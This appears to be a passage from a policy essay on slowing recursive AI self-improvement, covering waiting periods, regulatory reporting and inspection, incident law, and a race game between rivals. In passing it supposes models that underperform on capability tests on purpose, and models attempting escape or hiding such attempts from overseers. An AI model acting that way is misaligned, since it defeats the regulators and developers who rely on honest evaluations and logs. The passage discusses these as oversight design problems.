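Amodei announced a more lasting measure at the same time, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after completing a frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

The effect of a wait depends on how fast the loop is running. Suppose the newest model does research twice as fast as its predecessor, and the predecessor keeps working on the next model during a 14-day wait. If the predecessor alone would need 12 weeks to build the next model, it does a sixth of the work in those two weeks. The newest model then does the rest in five weeks. Without the wait, it would have done the whole job in six weeks, so the wait delays the next model by one week.

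| Time to build a successor with the older model | With the newest, no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 7 weeks | 10.3 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 1 week | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |

In the 12-week case, Anthropic's 14-day rule slows the loop only slightly, while a 90-day wait stops the newest model from contributing to its direct successor at all. The 14-day rule has more effect as generations get shorter. It also limits improvements to going round the loop at most 26 times a year, compared with about six times for a 60-day wait and about four for a 90-day wait. Like any minimum generation time, these limits rule out infinite growth but not very fast growth.

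A waiting period has practical advantages over a threshold because nobody has to estimate an acceleration factor, and an inspector can check the dates in a company's computer logs. But the rule applies to new frontier models, so its effect depends on how it defines them. A company that updated the same model every few days might never have to wait, unless the rule also covered updates. The company also has to separate capability research, which the rule restricts, from safety research, which it doesn't, even though the same experiment can serve both.

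### What Chan and colleagues want governments to do

A company can drop a voluntary rule when it becomes expensive. Chan and colleagues propose that governments prepare rules of their own before an intelligence explosion begins, because it would move faster than ordinary lawmaking. They start with standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, on matters that now only the companies can see:

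- *How likely an explosion is.* Companies would report how far computing, data and slow processes hold back their research, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Researchers need these figures to estimate r.
- *Whether one has begun.* The indicators would include the share of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient.
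- *How well people oversee the work.* Companies would describe how they decide to use a system more widely inside the company, where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, who supervises it and what has gone wrong.

Governments could go further and require independent evaluators to test a system before the company uses it internally. They could also place auditors or supervisors inside certain companies. Chan and colleagues compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of resident inspectors at power plants and with the work of the federal agency that supervises national banks. They would reserve the strictest requirements for companies whose systems are at the frontier of automated research or exceed a set level of skill at it.

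They suggest that governments consider slowing development by making safety measures a condition of continued work, or by limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Suppose a regulator allowed a gain of 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index every six months. Anthropic's recent pace of 19 points a year would be just within that limit. A company advancing ten times as fast would use up its allowance in about 19 days and then have to hold its systems at that level for more than five months.

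Such a limit would only be as good as the index. A company could train its models on abilities the tests don't cover, or put less effort into getting high scores from a model it didn't want to declare. A model that recognised the tests might also do badly on purpose. Besides the scores, inspectors would therefore need to see training records and how the company uses its models.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments, data centre operators and AI companies develop ways to pause particular research workloads. This would be far less disruptive than switching off a data centre that also serves hospitals and businesses. But an AI agent doing research may look much like one writing software for a customer, so the operator would need a way to tell them apart. Chan and colleagues want the most sensitive tests to run on isolated networks, and they want tools for verifying that companies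 and countries are keeping any agreement to slow down.

Amodei also wants legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier development. He rejects a complete stop because he thinks it is infeasible, would delay great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise would be easier to rely on if Anthropic specified what evidence would convince it.

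thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence along with it, and that the safety standard it sets for them is still badly inadequate.

### Laws that miss AI used inside companies

The first user of a new AI system is usually the company that built it. Chan and colleagues, citing Kwon and Casper among others, find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used for research inside companies or don't specify which indicators companies must report. The rules they cite include California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

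A law that requires safety tests only before public release would cover less of AI development during a fast transition. Suppose a company takes two months to prepare a release, but a successor arrives every six weeks. The company would have a better system before it could release the last one, and might decide to release neither. It could then build several generations without the law requiring any tests, even though the unreleased systems would be shaping their successors.

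Duties to report incidents have a similar weakness. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reach of this duty depends on a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal that June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about the duty may partly explain this. It recommends reading the law according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

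If a reporting duty applies only when an incident has done serious harm, regulators will not hear about a model's escape attempt that staff stopped in time, though they could learn from it without anyone having been seriously harmed. If the duty covers every attempted escape, reports would fall whether models stopped trying or got better at hiding their attempts. Regulators would need an independent check to tell the difference, such as an inspector who reads a sample of the logs.

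### Ball's two kinds of recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity for Hyperdimensional, thinks people debating a slowdown confuse two processes. In weak recursion, people use a technology to make more and better versions of it, as when iron tools helped smiths make more iron and railways carried the materials for new track. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

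Ball accepts METR's findings as good evidence of weak recursion in AI but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specify those tasks, following aims managers have set. The extra progress also depends on large spending on computing, so the money companies can raise limits it.

He calls it a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and he supports laws against it worldwide. He also supports embedded evaluators, audits, strong cybersecurity and public reports of worrying incidents. But he objects to a ban on using AI to improve AI. He says a ban would cover a long-standing practice, and that it could hold back medicine and take away tools that safety work needs, since every leading company relies on AI to monitor its agents and strengthen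 its defences.

This is a good argument against a blanket ban but a weaker one against limiting speed, because people can fall behind while they are still formally in charge. By Ball's definition, a manager who sets the aims for ten thousand agents but can read almost none of their work is still practising weak recursion. Ball himself expects that weak recursion could make AI advance faster over the coming year than it ever has, and make the best systems considerably more dangerous.

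The shift to strong recursion may also be too gradual to have a visible boundary. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. No particular percentage marks the point at which people have stopped directing the work, so a rule that applied only to strong recursion would be hard to enforce in time. A waiting period is a middle position, since it allows companies to use AI in research but requires them to pause before handing the work to each new system.

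### The costs and dangers of a brake

Any delay, even one of weeks, postpones the good that AI could do. Someone who dies of a disease in that time can't benefit from a later cure. Ball and Amodei both have medicine in mind when they argue against stopping AI.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of losing control to be worthwhile. Suppose a safe transition would bring 50 years of benefits, the same each year, and a loss of control would destroy all of them. A six-week delay gives up about 0.12 of those years, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing control by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. A six-month delay would have to lower it by about one point. People who think the risk is tiny, or that developers would waste the time, can reasonably reject even the six-week delay. Those who put the risk at 10 percent or more need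 only believe that developers would use the time moderately well to support a delay.

Whoever holds the power to stop the work could abuse it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows down every company except its favourite. That would make it easier to seize power, which is one of the dangers that slowing down is supposed to reduce. Inspectors could also leak methods that help a rival go faster.

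Careful design can make a power to halt AI development harder to abuse. A published limit that applies equally to every company above a certain level leaves less room for favouritism than a minister's discretion. A halt could expire after a few weeks unless a court or an independent body renewed it, and inspectors from several organisations could confirm that any company the government favoured had stopped too. These safeguards would not restrain a government that ignored its own courts. But such a government could probably pressure AI companies without a new law, so refusing to create the power offers only limited protection.

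### Rivals who don't stop

Developers most often justify continuing by saying that someone else would continue anyway. A hypothetical game with two companies shows when that reasoning holds. Each company chooses whether to start rapid AI self-improvement or wait. If both wait, each gets 6. If only one starts, it wins the race, and if both start, each is equally likely to win. Whenever at least one company starts, there is a probability p that people lose control of the AI, in which case both companies get −20. Otherwise, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 2.

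| Choice | Average result for the company | If p is 5% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It starts, the rival waits | 10 − 30p | 8.5 | 4 |
| It waits, the rival starts | 2 − 22p | 0.9 | −2.4 |
| Both start | 6 − 26p | 4.7 | 0.8 |

At a risk of 5 percent, each company does better by starting, whether or not the other does. So both start and get 4.7, although each would get 6 if both waited. Promises don't help much, because each company would gain by breaking its own.

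A company's incentives change when the risk exceeds about 13 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, it prefers to wait if its rival waits, but still prefers to start if its rival starts. It should therefore wait if it thinks the rival is more than about 62 percent likely to do so. At a risk of 40 percent, that threshold falls to about 23 percent.

Outside inspection can therefore change the result even if both companies stay just as selfish. An inspector who can confirm that the rival is waiting may raise a company's confidence from 50 to 90 percent, which is enough to change its choice when the risk is 20 percent. Better evidence of the danger would help too. At a risk of 5 percent, neither inspection nor better evidence is enough, and only a penalty for starting would keep both companies waiting. The penalty would have to exceed 3.8, the larger of the two gains from starting.

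Anthropic's policy takes this kind of conditional approach, including commitments to follow the stricter industry standards if the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads Anthropic's October filing as evidence of strong pressure in the opposite direction. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. A month later, it announced a 14-day waiting period without making it conditional on its rivals doing the same, but a delay that short puts it at little disadvantage.

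The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it. Supporting a general call is much easier than agreeing to a specific number of days and letting inspectors check.

Agreement between countries would be harder still. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes Amodei as wanting to hold China back, through export controls on chips and better security at American companies, while also negotiating a deal. The deal would include tests before release, a ban on uses such as designing biological weapons, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The export controls could give American companies a longer lead and so more time to be careful, but they could also make China less willing to accept inspectors or to believe that the United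 States would wait.

Without such a deal, a developer three months ahead could spend six weeks on repairs and still be in front, or pause for 14 days between generations for some time before losing its lead. It would fall behind if it stopped for a year, which it might need to do if it discovered that it didn't understand its newest system.
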